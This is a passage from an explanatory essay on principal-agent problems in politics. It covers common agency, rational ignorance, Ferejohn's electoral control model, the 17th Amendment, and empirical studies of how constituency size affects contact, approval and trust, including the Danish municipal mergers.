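| 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3 to 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Adding a fourth principal at 6, or even a hundred more between 3 and 7, gives the agency no extra room because the range of the principals' positions stays the same. With the fourth principal at 6, the measured drift falls slightly because the mean moves towards the agency's position. Adding a principal at 9 extends the range, and the agency uses all the extra room.

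Larger groups are more likely to include a principal with an extreme position. If each principal's position falls at random on a scale from 0 to 10, with every point equally likely, the average distance between the two most extreme principals is 10(n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of principals. This distance is 3.3 for two principals, 6 for four and 9 for twenty. The first few principals account for most of it, and it can never exceed 10.

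The argument depends on every principal having a veto. If any two of the three could pass a law, the principals at 3 and 5 would move the policy from 7 back to 5, and the agency would have no discretion. Common agency usually involves something like a veto, since no principal can order another to withdraw its threats or favours. Voters who elect one legislator by majority have no individual vetoes, so this mechanism does not make them lose control as their number grows.

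Monitoring matters here too, because principals cannot reverse a move they haven't noticed. They also won't reverse one if passing a law takes more effort than the reversal is worth. If the second chamber acts only for an improvement of more than 1, the agency can go to 8 and stay there. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that legislators do better to use procedures to constrain an agency in advance. For example, a rule that makes the agency announce its plans and hear objections gives affected groups time to protest before the policy is in place.

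### When separate principals do as well or better

The simplest remedy is to stop principals from interfering with each other's tasks. In the two-task model in *Incentives for Effort*, the bonus on each task returns to 0.80 if neither principal can see the other's outcome, or if a rule forbids them from tying rewards to it. According to the notes, this is hard to arrange in politics. It also does not help if all the principals depend on the same output.

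Bernheim and Whinston suggest an intermediary who takes the principals' separate offers and makes a single offer to the agent. If the intermediary doesn't mind risk, the result is as good as if the principals had cooperated. This works only if the principals can't deal with the agent directly, because otherwise each would again find it worthwhile to undo the common offer. For the same reason, payments the principals make to one another beforehand don't change the outcome.

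Other writers have tried to design better contracts. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes contingent monitoring, in which a principal decides whether to look further based partly on the results already seen. This can lead principals to coordinate their rewards, provided that the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as it becomes richer. *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) finds that standard separate contracts can waste a significant part of the available gains. It adapts a method for coordinating principals so that it works when they cannot see the agent's action.

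A second principal can improve matters even without coordinating with the first. The comparison so far has been with a single principal who cares about everything that matters, but real supervisors often do not. Suppose a power company has two tasks, keeping its plants safe and keeping its prices low, and the public values them equally. With r·k·σ² = 0.25, a regulator who cares only about safety would offer a bonus of 0.80 for safety and nothing for low prices. If a second regulator cares only about prices and the two act independently, the company faces a bonus of 0.67 on each task. The joint gain is 94 per cent higher than under the safety regulator alone, and rivalry between the two regulators leaves it only 3 per cent lower than under a single regulator who cared about both tasks.

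Principals can compete more aggressively when they have more in common. They do in Dutta, Levine and Modica's model in *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't*, where principals pay to commit themselves to rewards or punishments and see only imperfect signals of what the agent did. Principals in this model also never prefer rewards to punishments.

### Whom Swiss legislators follow

Legislators are common agents, meaning that each serves several principals at once. Constituents can vote against them, while parties and interest groups can give or withhold campaign support. These principals often want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whom a legislator is following.

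*Who is the Ultimate Boss of Legislators*, a working paper by Stadelmann and Torrens (2021), separates them using 1,503 votes by 80 members of the upper house of the Swiss parliament on 57 proposals. As in Matsusaka's American data, later referendums on the same texts show what the majority wanted, here in each member's canton. For parties, the study uses their official recommendations to voters. For interest groups, it uses a public register in which members must list their affiliations, and matches each listed organisation to the recommendation of its national umbrella body. A member on the board of a chemical company, for instance, counts as connected to the main business federation.

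Stadelmann and Torrens then estimate how much more likely a member is to vote yes if one principal switches from no to yes. The first column of figures gives estimates that consider each principal separately. The second gives estimates that account for all three, with the other two held at no.

| Principal that switches from no to yes | Rise in chance of a yes vote, alone (percentage points) | Rise with the other principals held at no |
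|---|---|---|
| Constituents | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Interest groups | 28.7 | 17.6 |
| Party | 61.6 | 72.4 |

The 10 per cent weight for constituents also appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Who Is the Ultimate Boss of Legislators* (2020). A low weight does not mean that members usually defied their constituents, because the principals' positions overlapped. Parties backed 72 per cent of the proposals constituents favoured and 32 per cent of those constituents opposed. When all three principals were in favour, members voted yes 97 per cent of the time.

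Stadelmann and Torrens go too far in inferring, from three weights that add up to almost exactly 100, that members' own ideology hardly matters. As they acknowledge, the total depends on holding the other principals at no, and a simpler statistical model leaves ideology a minor role. The relative weights are more reliable, since dividing the three estimated coefficients by their sum gives 11, 17 and 72 per cent. But politicians tend to join parties they agree with, so the data cannot show whether a member who votes with the party is obeying it or simply shares its views.

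The timing of the votes also makes parties look more influential, relative to constituents, than they were. Members voted before the referendum and had to guess what their constituents wanted, so some who tried to follow them will have guessed wrong. Parties also made their referendum recommendations after the parliamentary vote, so these may partly reflect how their own members had just voted.

The weight for interest groups seems to conflict with an earlier result for the same chamber. Portmann, Eichenberger and Stadelmann (2015), in *How Lobbying Affects Representation*, found that interest groups did not affect how often upper-house members voted against their constituents, although another study had found an effect in the lower house. Both findings could be right if the groups move members' votes towards their constituents' wishes about as often as away from them, because lobbying would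 then change individual votes without adding much to drift.

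## What voters can control when each has little weight

The voters of a district share one decision, whether to keep their legislator or elect someone else. No voter can dismiss the legislator alone, or set a separate penalty the way each principal does in common agency. A voter's influence depends on the chance that one ballot changes the result, which shrinks as the electorate grows.

### Rational ignorance

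The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters often have good reason to know little about politics. Information about a legislator benefits a voter only if it changes their vote and that vote changes the result, so being informed is worth at most the voter's stake in the election times the chance that their vote decides it. Political scientists call this argument rational ignorance.

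Suppose n other people vote, each equally likely to choose either of two candidates. One more vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half, and for large n the chance of that is close to

√(2/(π·n)).

The square root appears because the candidates in an even race usually finish within a few multiples of √n votes of each other, so a tie is one of roughly √n likely results. The chance of a tie is 0.8 per cent with 10,000 other voters and 0.08 per cent with a million, so a hundred times as many voters make a tie a tenth as likely.

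If each voter instead chooses the first candidate with probability s, the chance of a tie is

√(2/(π·n)) × (4s(1 − s))^(n/2).

When s is one half, the bracket equals 1 and doesn't change the chance. When s is 0.51, the bracket is 0.9996. Raising it to the power n/2 cuts the chance to about a seventh for 10,000 voters and to almost zero for a million.

Both calculations assume that voters know s, but nobody knows it before an election. If every value of s from 0.45 to 0.55 is equally likely, the chance in a large electorate is about 10/n, so multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides the chance by about 100.

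| Other voters (n) | s is exactly 0.50 | s is exactly 0.51 | s is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.00001 |

If the better candidate would make a voter $5,000 better off, being informed is worth at most $40 to that voter in an exactly even race with 10,000 other voters, and at most $4 in one with a million. With the uncertainty in the last column, these values fall to $5 and 5 cents. The free-riding is worse here than among the flat owners, because one owner who paid for a survey could protect everyone, while one well-informed voter would have to persuade others to protect anyone.

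A voter's stake can also be tiny. CORE Econ's *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents* gives the example of a cut in clothing tariffs that would cost 500 clothing workers €2,000 each and save two million consumers €1 each. Few consumers would email their legislator about it, even though together they would gain twice what the workers would lose.

The argument is weaker for voters who care about other people. In the last column, the chance of deciding the election falls in proportion to n, but the number of people affected rises in the same proportion. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at one cent would then find being informed worth up to about $500, whether the electorate has 10,000 members or a million. Some people also follow politics because they enjoy it.

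### A standard for re-election

Voters who never read a committee report still notice whether they have work and whether the roads are passable. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out how far they can control an official by judging only such results. In his model, each term goes like this:

1. Voters set a standard, K, that the incumbent must meet to be re-elected.
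2. The incumbent learns how favourable conditions are, θ, and then chooses an effort, a.
3. Voters see only the result, a·θ, so they cannot tell a lazy incumbent from an unlucky one. They re-elect the incumbent if the result is at least K.

The incumbent never does more than the standard requires. Meeting it takes little effort in good conditions, but in bad ones it may take more effort than the office is worth, and the incumbent then does nothing.

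Suppose that θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that each unit of effort lowers the incumbent's payoff by one unit, and that staying in office raises it by 0.8. If voters set the standard K at 0.4, the incumbent needs an effort of 0.4/θ to meet it, and will make that effort only when θ is at least 0.5. The incumbent therefore meets the standard half the time, and the average result is 0.2. Raising the standard to 0.6 lowers the average to 0.15, because the incumbent gives up three times out of four. Lowering it to 0.2 also gives an average of 0.15, because the incumbent meets the standard three times out of four but delivers only 0.2 each time.

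Voters can demand more when the incumbent has more to lose. Ferejohn found that they do better when the office is more valuable, and worse when only two parties compete, because a defeated party can expect to return to power soon. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrected his conclusion that voters should keep the same standard forever. Voters get more effort early on if they relax the standard over time, because the prospect of an easier standard later gives the incumbent more reason to keep the office now.

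This calculation does not depend on the number of voters. If all voters want the same thing and experience the same results, a million of them control the incumbent as well as one would, and monitoring takes them almost no effort.

### The cheapest majority

In Ferejohn's model, voters lose control of the incumbent when the incumbent can divide the benefits among them and each voter looks only at their own share. Suppose three voters each demand 3. The incumbent needs only two votes, so they deliver 3 to each of two voters and nothing to the third. The third voter would do better to demand only 2, because the incumbent could then win a majority by delivering 5 instead of 6. One of the other two would then get nothing and have a reason to demand even less. The undercutting stops only when all three demand nothing, and the incumbent then makes no effort.

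A challenger cannot help voters by promising more, because once in office the challenger would face the same low demands and have no reason to keep the promise.

This happens because the incumbent can reward some voters and leave out others, and it happens with three voters just as it does with three million. A legislator can leave one village without a new road but cannot clean the air for only some of the households there. When everyone receives the same benefit, a voter gains nothing by asking for less, so voters should lose control mainly over benefits that politicians can target.

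Voters can solve this problem by judging the incumbent on the total benefits to all of them. If the three voters re-elect the incumbent only when their benefits add up to 6, however they are divided, the incumbent gains nothing by leaving someone out. Ferejohn showed that voters who agree on such a rule regain the control a single voter would have. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, and he suggested that its advantages might explain why so many voters seem to practise it.

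The rule lets voters control how much the incumbent produces but not who receives it, so an incumbent could meet the standard while giving everything to friends. As Ferejohn acknowledged, voters will also disagree about which total to use, and candidates will try to tempt groups of them away from a shared standard. The number of voters may matter here after all, because thirty flat owners can agree on a standard much more easily than a million voters can. A published figure such as the unemployment rate can serve as a ready-made standard, but only for what it measures.

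### When ignorance does less harm

A large electorate can be much better informed than its average member. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of picking the better candidate, the majority is right 58 per cent of the time among 101 voters, 98 per cent of the time among 10,001, and practically always among a million.

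Rational ignorance may shrink each voter's edge over a coin toss, but a large electorate can make up for some of the loss. The majority's reliability depends on that edge multiplied by the square root of the number of voters, so a million voters with a 50.1 per cent chance of being right do as well as 10,000 with a 51 per cent chance. If the chance falls to 49 per cent, however, the majority of a million is almost certainly wrong.

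Independence is the less plausible assumption, because voters watch the same broadcasts and hear the same rumours. If a false story misleads most of them in three elections out of ten, the majority will be wrong about that often however many people vote. Officials may then act on the mistake. Maskin and Tirole point out in *The Politician and the Judge* that the need to win re-election disciplines officials but can also make them pander to public opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. An official who panders may stay close to what voters currently want while doing something those voters will regret.

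A small share of informed voters may also be enough to elect the better candidate. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 voters vote for the candidate they know is better, while the rest toss coins. The informed voters give that candidate a lead of 500, and the others rarely produce a margin of more than 200 either way. In an electorate of a million, the informed voters' lead is 50,000 and the others' margin is rarely more than about 2,000, so the informed minority is even more decisive.

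But uninformed voters do not choose at random. If they make up 95 per cent of the electorate and favour the worse candidate by 53 to 47, their margin is 5.7 per cent of the electorate, which outweighs the informed 5 per cent. Informed voters may also want something different from everyone else. The clothing workers are likely to know exactly how their legislator voted on the tariff, and a legislator who fears them will depart from the consumers' wishes.

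### Choosing like-minded representatives

In Ferejohn's model, voters use elections to punish poor performance. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasted this with the view that voters use elections to select good representatives. A legislator who already wants what the voters want hardly needs watching. If voters can recognise such a candidate, for example by party label, the size of the electorate hardly matters.

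If voters have to learn a legislator's views from the legislator's record, they still need monitoring. Suppose one candidate in five shares the voters' views and always votes as they wish. The others vote against the voters' wishes in half of all terms, and neither kind changes its behaviour to win votes. Voters replace any legislator they catch voting against their wishes, but each replacement has only a one-in-five chance of being like-minded. If voters catch every wrong vote, the chance that a like-minded legislator holds the seat rises from 20 per cent to 72 per cent after ten elections. If they catch only a tenth of wrong votes, it rises to 28 per cent.

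Candidates can also pretend to share their voters' views, and sometimes no candidate really does. If every candidate in a district is wealthy, for instance, poorer voters may not find one who shares their views, however carefully they look.

Selecting good politicians can also weaken the sanctions voters use against poor performance. Ferejohn assumed that all politicians are alike, so voters lose nothing by dismissing an incumbent who missed the standard. Fearon argued that this no longer holds once politicians differ. If voters think the incumbent is even slightly better than the challenger, they will want to keep the incumbent after a bad term, and an incumbent who knows this has less reason to work hard. Selection can instead strengthen incentives if poor results make voters doubt the incumbent's quality, because even an official who does not share their views will then try to look like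 one who does.

Both theories predict that legislators will often agree with their voters, so we cannot tell the theories apart from agreement alone. Term limits help because a legislator in a final term was chosen by voters but no longer faces the threat of losing the next election. Matsusaka's comparison of legislators' votes with referendum results favours selection.

### The 17th Amendment

Until 1913, the US Constitution had state legislatures choose the members of the Senate. The 17th Amendment gave the choice to each state's voters. Gailmard and Jenkins (2006), in *Agency Problems and Electoral Institutions*, used this change to study what happens when a large group of amateurs takes over from a small group of experts. (Gailmard also built the model of two committees and one bureau.)

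They reasoned that state legislators knew what senators were doing and could hold them closely to a standard, but that this standard was the legislators' own and might differ from the public's. Voters would hold senators to the public's standard, but less closely. Senators chosen by voters should therefore follow their state's electorate better on average, but also have more discretion.

Splitting the average squared departure into two parts, as in the roof example, shows the trade-off. The parts here are the square of the average departure and the variance of the departures. Suppose senators chosen by a legislature depart from what the public wants by 3 units on average, with a variance of 1. Their average squared departure is then 3² + 1 = 10. If direct election reduces the average departure to zero but raises the variance to 9, the average squared departure falls slightly, to 9. If it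 raises the variance to 16, the average squared departure rises to 16 and the public is worse off than before.

Gailmard and Jenkins had no direct measure of what each state's voters wanted, so they used the Democratic share of the state's presidential vote. They measured senators' positions with DW-Nominate scores, which use legislators' votes to place them on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The data cover 1,574 state delegations in presidential election years from 1872 to 2004. They tested the first prediction with each delegation's average score and the second with the largest gap between its members' scores. The gap is a good measure because two senators from one state answer to the same electorate.

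For the first prediction, Gailmard and Jenkins estimated a curve relating a state's presidential vote to its senators' average score. The curve implies that a state that voted 40 per cent Democratic had senators about 0.29 points more conservative than a state that voted 60 per cent Democratic before the amendment, and about 0.16 points more conservative after it. They regard the flatter curve as better representation, because small differences between moderate states no longer produced very different senators.

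That reading is questionable. A flatter curve means less responsiveness, which fell by almost half in this range. The change is an improvement only if senators had been too extreme for their states. Vote shares and DW-Nominate scores cannot establish this because they use different scales. Gailmard and Jenkins acknowledged the problem and compared senators with an assumed straight line between the extremes of both scales. The statistical evidence for the change is also less secure than it first appears. Their earlier draft, *Agency, Monitoring, and Electoral Institutions* (2005), treated states with senators from two parties differently, and two of its three estimates that describe the change narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

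The second result is more useful for measuring drift, because the average drift of a state's two senators is at least half the gap between them, and calculating that minimum requires no measure of public opinion. For example, if the senators score −0.2 and 0.2, their average distance from the voters' preferred position is at least 0.2, wherever that position lies on the scale. Gailmard and Jenkins's main estimate implies that the amendment widened the gap by about 28 per cent. When they looked only at 1880 to 1932, the increase was roughly 50 per cent.

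A higher minimum does not prove that drift rose, because both senators could have stood close together and far from the voters before the amendment. The main estimate also includes the effect of states electing one senator from each party, which the amendment made easier. In a simpler regression that held this constant, the estimate was about half as large and just missed statistical significance. An evenly divided state that elects a Democrat in one year and a Republican in another may still be monitoring both of them adequately. Gailmard and Jenkins say they cannot tell whether senators were pursuing their own views, serving interest groups or building different coalitions of voters. If senators were building different coalitions, the gap partly reflects the spread of preferences within the state.

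Other changes in American politics could also have produced these results:

- Many states had already introduced primary elections through which voters influenced the choice of senator, so the amendment may have changed little. This would make it harder to find any effect, and so does not explain the effects that Gailmard and Jenkins found.
- National politics changed greatly over 132 years, and so did the meaning of a Democratic vote. The results survived when Gailmard and Jenkins took account of scores in each state's House delegation. In the published version, *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate* (2009), they reported no similar changes in the House, whose elections the amendment left alone.
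- The amendment may have been a result of political change as well as a cause. Schleicher (2013), in *The Seventeenth Amendment and Federalism in an Age of National Political Parties*, asks why state legislatures were so eager to give up the power to choose senators. If they had already lost interest in controlling them, some of the extra discretion would have come anyway.

The comparison with the House makes a general national trend an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a change that affected only the Senate. The amendment also cannot show the effect of the number of principals alone, because the voters who replaced the legislators were both more numerous and less expert.

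Gailmard and Jenkins left open whether senators changed their behaviour or voters replaced them. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Senatorial Responsiveness to Constituency Preferences*, which covers a longer period than earlier studies, reports evidence of both. Direct election also seems to have made senators better monitors in one respect. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* compares the Senate with the House and finds that the amendment greatly increased the Senate's readiness to investigate the executive branch when different parties controlled the Senate and the executive.

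## Contact and trust as constituencies grow

The 17th Amendment made US senators answer directly to their states' voters, whose numbers vary widely. When Lee and Oppenheimer published *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999), California's two senators represented 32 million people and Wyoming's two represented 480,000. If people lose touch with an agent as their number grows, Californians should hear from their senators less often than people in Wyoming, and may think less of them.

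Researchers have mostly looked for these two differences because they can ask people in a survey whether they have met their senator and whether they approve of the senator's work. Contact and approval are only proxies for drift.

### A time budget

Suppose a representative sets aside 1,000 hours a year for constituents, about 20 hours a week, and sees them privately for ten minutes each. That allows 6,000 meetings a year.

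| Constituents | Time for each per year | Share met in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12 minutes | everyone |
| 50,000 | 72 seconds | 12% |
| 480,000 (Wyoming) | 7.5 seconds | 1.3% |
| 700,000 (a US House district) | 5 seconds | 0.9% |
| 32,000,000 (California) | 0.1 seconds | 0.02% |

Each doubling of the constituency halves the time a representative has per person, so most of the loss in personal contact comes well before a constituency reaches the size of a modern American district. Cutting a House district from 700,000 people to 500,000 would raise the share of constituents a representative meets in a year only from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent. *The Case for Enlarging the House of Representatives*, a report from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, concedes that no likely enlargement would bring back the face-to-face politics of the early republic. Its argument about requests for help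 is stronger, since an office with fewer constituents can spend longer on each one.

Public meetings let a senator reach more people in the same time. If a meeting for 100 people takes two hours including travel, 1,000 hours a year are enough to reach 50,000 people. Over a six-year term, a senator could in principle see more than half of Wyoming's population this way, but less than 1 per cent of California's. The actual shares would be smaller because many of the same people would come every time.

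Staff can replace some of the representative's own time. Ten assistants who each spend 1,500 hours a year on constituents raise the total for a House district from 5 seconds per person to 82, but the staff has to grow as fast as the constituency to maintain that figure. Money for travel also saves time. If a senator spends 500 of the 1,000 hours traveling, halving the journey times by flying increases the time for meetings from 500 hours to 750.

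In *Constituency Size and Evaluations of Government*, Bowen (2022) describes a 2018 vote by Pennsylvania's lower house to shrink from 203 members to 151. The change would have given each member an average of 34 per cent more constituents, and 26 per cent less time for each one if working hours stayed the same. Supporters called the chamber inefficient and expensive. Opponents warned that members would talk to constituents less and rely more on staff. The amendment eventually failed.

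### Letters, polls and broadcasts

Congress receives between 25 and 35 million messages a year, according to Congressional Management Foundation figures cited by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. That is 46,000 to 65,000 for each office. A member who spent one minute on each message would need 770 to 1,080 hours a year, about the entire time budget above.

A representative can learn what the district wants from a poll, without reading every message from constituents. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share who hold an opinion to within about 3 percentage points, whether the district has 50,000 residents or 50 million. So less contact per resident need not leave the representative less well informed.

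People who write to their representative are not a random sample of the district. Suppose 60 per cent of a district of 700,000 oppose a law and the rest support it. If 5 in every 1,000 opponents and 15 in every 1,000 supporters send a letter, the office receives 2,100 letters against the law and 4,200 in favour. A legislator who follows the mail will vote against the majority. A bigger district produces more letters with the same bias, whereas the bias cannot arise in a village where the representative meets everyone. LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?* makes the related point that members of Congress, with their limited resources, see only a small part of their constituencies, normally the most active groups.

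Constituents also need to learn about their representative, and broadcasting can inform far more of them than meetings can. A news report about a vote is as useful to each of 700,000 people as it would be to each of seven. Newer technology has helped less than one might expect. The Congressional Institute (2007) found that telephone town halls let members of Congress reach very many constituents, but that the overall share reached remained extremely low.

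Media attention can outweigh the advantage of a small district. The Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* discusses a survey in which only 22 per cent of respondents could pick out the name of their state legislator, 16 per cent fewer than could identify their member of the US House, even though state legislators usually represent far fewer people.

### Senators from large and small states

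The Senate is a natural place to study the effects of constituency size because senators do the same job for very different numbers of people. Bowen lists a 1990 study by John Hibbing and John Alford among the first to use these differences. Oppenheimer (1996), in *The Representational Experience*, then analysed the Senate Election Study, a survey that asked people whether they had contact with senators, why they got in touch and what they thought of the senators' work.

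Oppenheimer compared three possible influences on these relationships: the state's population, the chamber (House members face voters every two years and senators every six), and how close a senator was to the next election. State population mattered far more than the other two. People in small states had closer relationships with their senators than people in populous states did, and closer than constituents had with their House members.

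The election-cycle result suggests that senators don't keep in touch mainly because they fear losing their seats. If they did, contact should depend a good deal on how soon they face the voters. Limited time explains the pattern more simply, since a senator from California can meet only a tiny share of the state in any year, however worried about re-election.

*Sizing Up the Senate* covered campaign finance and federal spending as well as contact. Its survey results, as Parker and Goodman summarise them in *Our State's Never Had Better Friends* (2013), agree with the earlier ones: people in less populous states were more likely to contact their senators and to ask them for help. They also cite a 1998 study by Sarah Binder, Forrest Maltzman and Lee Sigelman, which found that senators from small states were more popular.

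Part of this gap in contact may be harmless, because a Californian with a lost pension cheque can go to a House member instead of a senator. In the 1990s California had 52 House members and two senators, or one member of Congress for about every 590,000 people. Wyoming had three members of Congress, or one for every 160,000. Wyoming therefore had less than four times as many members of Congress per person as California, but 67 times as many senators per person.

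Personal meetings are also too rare to explain much of the difference in popularity. Even if every private meeting raised a person's chance of approving of the senator from 50 per cent to 100, six years of meetings would raise approval in Wyoming by less than 4 points. If contact makes small-state senators popular, it must work mostly through public events, help from staff, or what people hear from neighbours who have met the senator.

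In Vanderbilt University's *Byrd's leadership style fit mold* (2010), Oppenheimer suggests that senators with fewer constituents also have time to manage the Senate's work, and points out that several effective Democratic leaders, among them Robert Byrd, Mike Mansfield and Tom Daschle, came from small states. A Wyoming senator could halve the hours spent on constituents and still have 33 times as many per person as a Californian colleague. But the examples prove little, because large states have also produced Democratic leaders, including Lyndon Johnson of Texas in the 1950s and Chuck Schumer of New York, who became leader in 2017.

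### Visits that do not win goodwill

The political scientist Richard Fenno travelled with members of the House in the 1970s and described how they built trust through visits, meetings and careful explanation. He called this a member's "home style". Later writers argued that such ties protect legislators at elections and so reduce the pressure to vote as their constituents want. On this view, contact could increase drift. In the baseline formula d = g/(p·k), goodwill would lower k, because constituents who like their representative punish a departure less severely.

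*Senators at Home* (Kaslovsky 2021) tests whether local attention can take the place of agreement on policy. It combines records of senators' travel and staffing with surveys from 2011 to 2018. Visits did not reliably raise approval, and may have reduced it among constituents who disagreed with the senator's ideology. The evidence on local staff was inconsistent. Kaslovsky concludes that home style is not an effective substitute for policy representation when politics is polarised.

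A visit may lower approval by reminding opponents what the senator stands for. If so, the fall is a sign that the visit helped them monitor the senator. But senators choose where to go, and one in political trouble may visit the places where support is already slipping.

Kaslovsky also found that senators were significantly more likely to send resources to areas with important campaign donors. An average such as 7.5 seconds per constituent therefore does not show the large differences between people. Access to a senator is more valuable in a state where the senator has time for only a few constituents.

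The evidence on office budgets is also mixed. Parker and Goodman studied how senators spend their official allowances on staff, travel and mail, and how this affects constituents' impressions of them. Spending helped senators build a reputation for service or for policy expertise. But its effect on their reputation for service depended partly on the state's population density and on whether its two senators belonged to the same party. Density made no difference to their reputation for expertise. A senator can show expertise on television, whereas helping constituents with claims takes staff time for each case. Density also differs from population size. Delaware has few people, but they live close together, so a senator can get round the state in a day.

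### House districts and state legislatures

Senators represent whole states, so constituency size can be separated from state population by comparing House districts but not by comparing senators. After the 2000 census, Montana and Wyoming, both large, rural states with small populations, each had one House seat, but Montana's member represented about 900,000 people and Wyoming's about 500,000.

*Constituency population and representation in the U.S. House* (Frederick 2008) used the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, to see whether such differences matter. People in more populous districts had less access to their representatives and approved of them less. According to the American Academy's report on these results, people in smaller districts were more likely to have had contact with their representative, to ask for help, and to think that the member kept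 in touch.

This is better evidence than the Senate offers, but House districts differ much less in population than states do. Comparing districts of 500,000 and 900,000 constituents provides little evidence of what would happen at 50,000 or 50 million. The study also leaves out members' votes, which Frederick examined separately.

Constituency size varies more widely among state legislatures. New Hampshire has 400 seats in its lower house, while California, with nearly thirty times the population, has 80. Bowen used this variation to study opinions of state government, drawing on nine Pew Research Center polls between 1997 and 2012 that asked people whether they viewed their state government favourably.

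A national poll may include too few people from a small state to give a reliable average. Bowen therefore combined the polls and estimated how opinion varied with people's characteristics and the state they lived in, then weighted each estimate by the number of people in the state with those characteristics. This method is known as multilevel regression and poststratification. Residents of states with larger constituencies had less favourable opinions of their state government on average, and an analysis of individual respondents gave the same result.

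Wolak asked a different question in *Why Do People Trust their State Government?* (2020) and reached a similar conclusion. Bowen reports that survey respondents were more likely to distrust their state government if they lived in a state with larger constituencies. Wolak also considered how far people lived from the state capital, and some versions of the analysis accounted for other features of the legislature and how liberal the state's policies were.

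Bowen checked several rival explanations, including state population, people's party loyalties, their opinion of the federal government and how professional the legislature was. None of them accounted for the result, and neither did a few states with unusually large constituencies. Still, constituency size and state population are hard to separate with fifty states, because states have largely stopped adding seats as they grow. California could have few people per legislator only if it had thousands of legislators. And the polls covered the state government as a whole, including the governor, whose constituency is the entire state.

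### Larger or more varied?

Schaffner, Schiller and Sellers examined 552 approval ratings of senators from 1981 to 1997 and tested eight possible influences, from press coverage to the local economy. Brown University's *Senators' approval ratings influenced largely by factors beyond control* (2003) reports that state population had one of the most notable links with approval. It suggests that larger states are harder to represent because they tend to be more diverse.

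Variety alone can produce such a link. Suppose approval is 60 per cent in every uniform state and 50 per cent in every varied one, whatever their populations. If eight of ten small states are uniform, but only two of ten large ones, average approval is 58 per cent in the small states and 52 per cent in the large ones. Size seems to lower approval by six points, although it has no effect. A researcher who compared only uniform states would find no gap between small and large ones.

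Enlarging a constituency can also make its residents' preferences more varied. Suppose two districts have equal populations, and their residents' preferences average 3 and 7 on some scale, with a variance of 4 in each. If the two representatives stand at 3 and 7, neither drifts, and the average squared distance between residents and their representative is 4. If the districts merge, the new average is 5. Each old average is 2 away from it, so the variance rises to 4 + 2² = 8. A single representative who stands at 5 doesn't drift either, but the average squared distance has doubled, and approval would probably fall.

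Bowen treats this growing heterogeneity, along with weaker contact, as a reason large districts cause dissatisfaction. That makes sense for explaining approval, but researchers studying drift should remove the effect of heterogeneity. A larger constituency can therefore lower approval even if representatives have not moved further from what their constituents want.

State economies and federal funding also complicate the comparison. Schaffner and his co-authors found that senators from states with weak economies had lower ratings. Lee and Oppenheimer showed that less populous states receive more federal funding per person because they have as many senators as populous ones. Some of the popularity of small-state senators may therefore be gratitude for federal spending.

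Size alone looks like an even weaker explanation in a Gallup poll of trust in state government. Trust differed by 11 percentage points between the ten most populous states and the ten least populous, and the other states fell in between. Outside the Beltway's *Trust In State Government* called the finding possibly specious because Gallup had not separated population from diversity and geographic sprawl. The gap is best read as the combined effect of all the differences between large and small states.

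### Distrust as a result of monitoring

People usually trust local government more than state government, and state government more than the national one. Wolak and Kelleher Palus (2010) note that before the early 1970s people often preferred the national government. The order of sizes has not changed since then, so size alone may not explain the ranking.

News coverage may explain part of the current ranking. In *News They Don't Hear*, Donovan, Tolbert and Bowler report an experiment in which critical news substantially reduced trust in local and state governments but not in the national government, which people already trusted little. They suggest that people trust local and state governments more partly because they hear less criticism of them.

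This makes trust a poor proxy for drift. A mayor whom no newspaper covers can hire relatives and keep the town's trust, while a national minister who did the same would soon lose the public's. In the baseline formula, more coverage reduces drift by raising the chance of detection, but it also lowers trust. Larger constituencies can therefore be more distrustful partly because their representatives get more coverage.

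### The Danish mergers

All the American studies compare places that already differed in ways other than size. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew explain that the size of a local government is typically a response to political problems. For example, a town in financial difficulty might merge with its neighbour to save money, and its residents might have lost faith in the council long before the merger.

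In 2007 Denmark's central government cut the number of municipalities from 271 to 98 by merging some of them, and left the others as they were. Lassen and Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, used surveys from before and after the reform to measure internal political efficacy, a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it.

The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in merged municipalities with the change elsewhere. Suppose that efficacy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 60 to 52 in merged municipalities and from 61 to 59 in the others. The estimated effect of merging is a fall of 6 points, since 2 of the 8 points would have been lost anyway. Differences that stayed the same throughout, such as one town being richer than another, drop out of the calculation. Lassen and Serritzlew also matched merged municipalities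 with similar unmerged ones. They found that an increase in size reduced efficacy considerably.

This is the best evidence here that size itself changes how citizens relate to their government, but it holds only if efficacy would have changed in the same way in both groups without the reform. Besides adding residents, a merger closes a familiar town hall, replaces councillors people knew and reorganises services, so some of the fall in efficacy may come from disruption that would fade with time.

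Efficacy is also a less direct measure of drift than approval is, because a citizen can feel lost in local politics while the council does just what that citizen wants. The result bears more directly on monitoring, since people who doubt that they understand local politics are less likely to check what the council is doing. Lassen's *Size and Equal Opportunity in the Democratic Process* argues that large municipalities may also widen the gap in efficacy between social groups. If the least confident people stop participating first, the council will hear from an increasingly unrepresentative minority.

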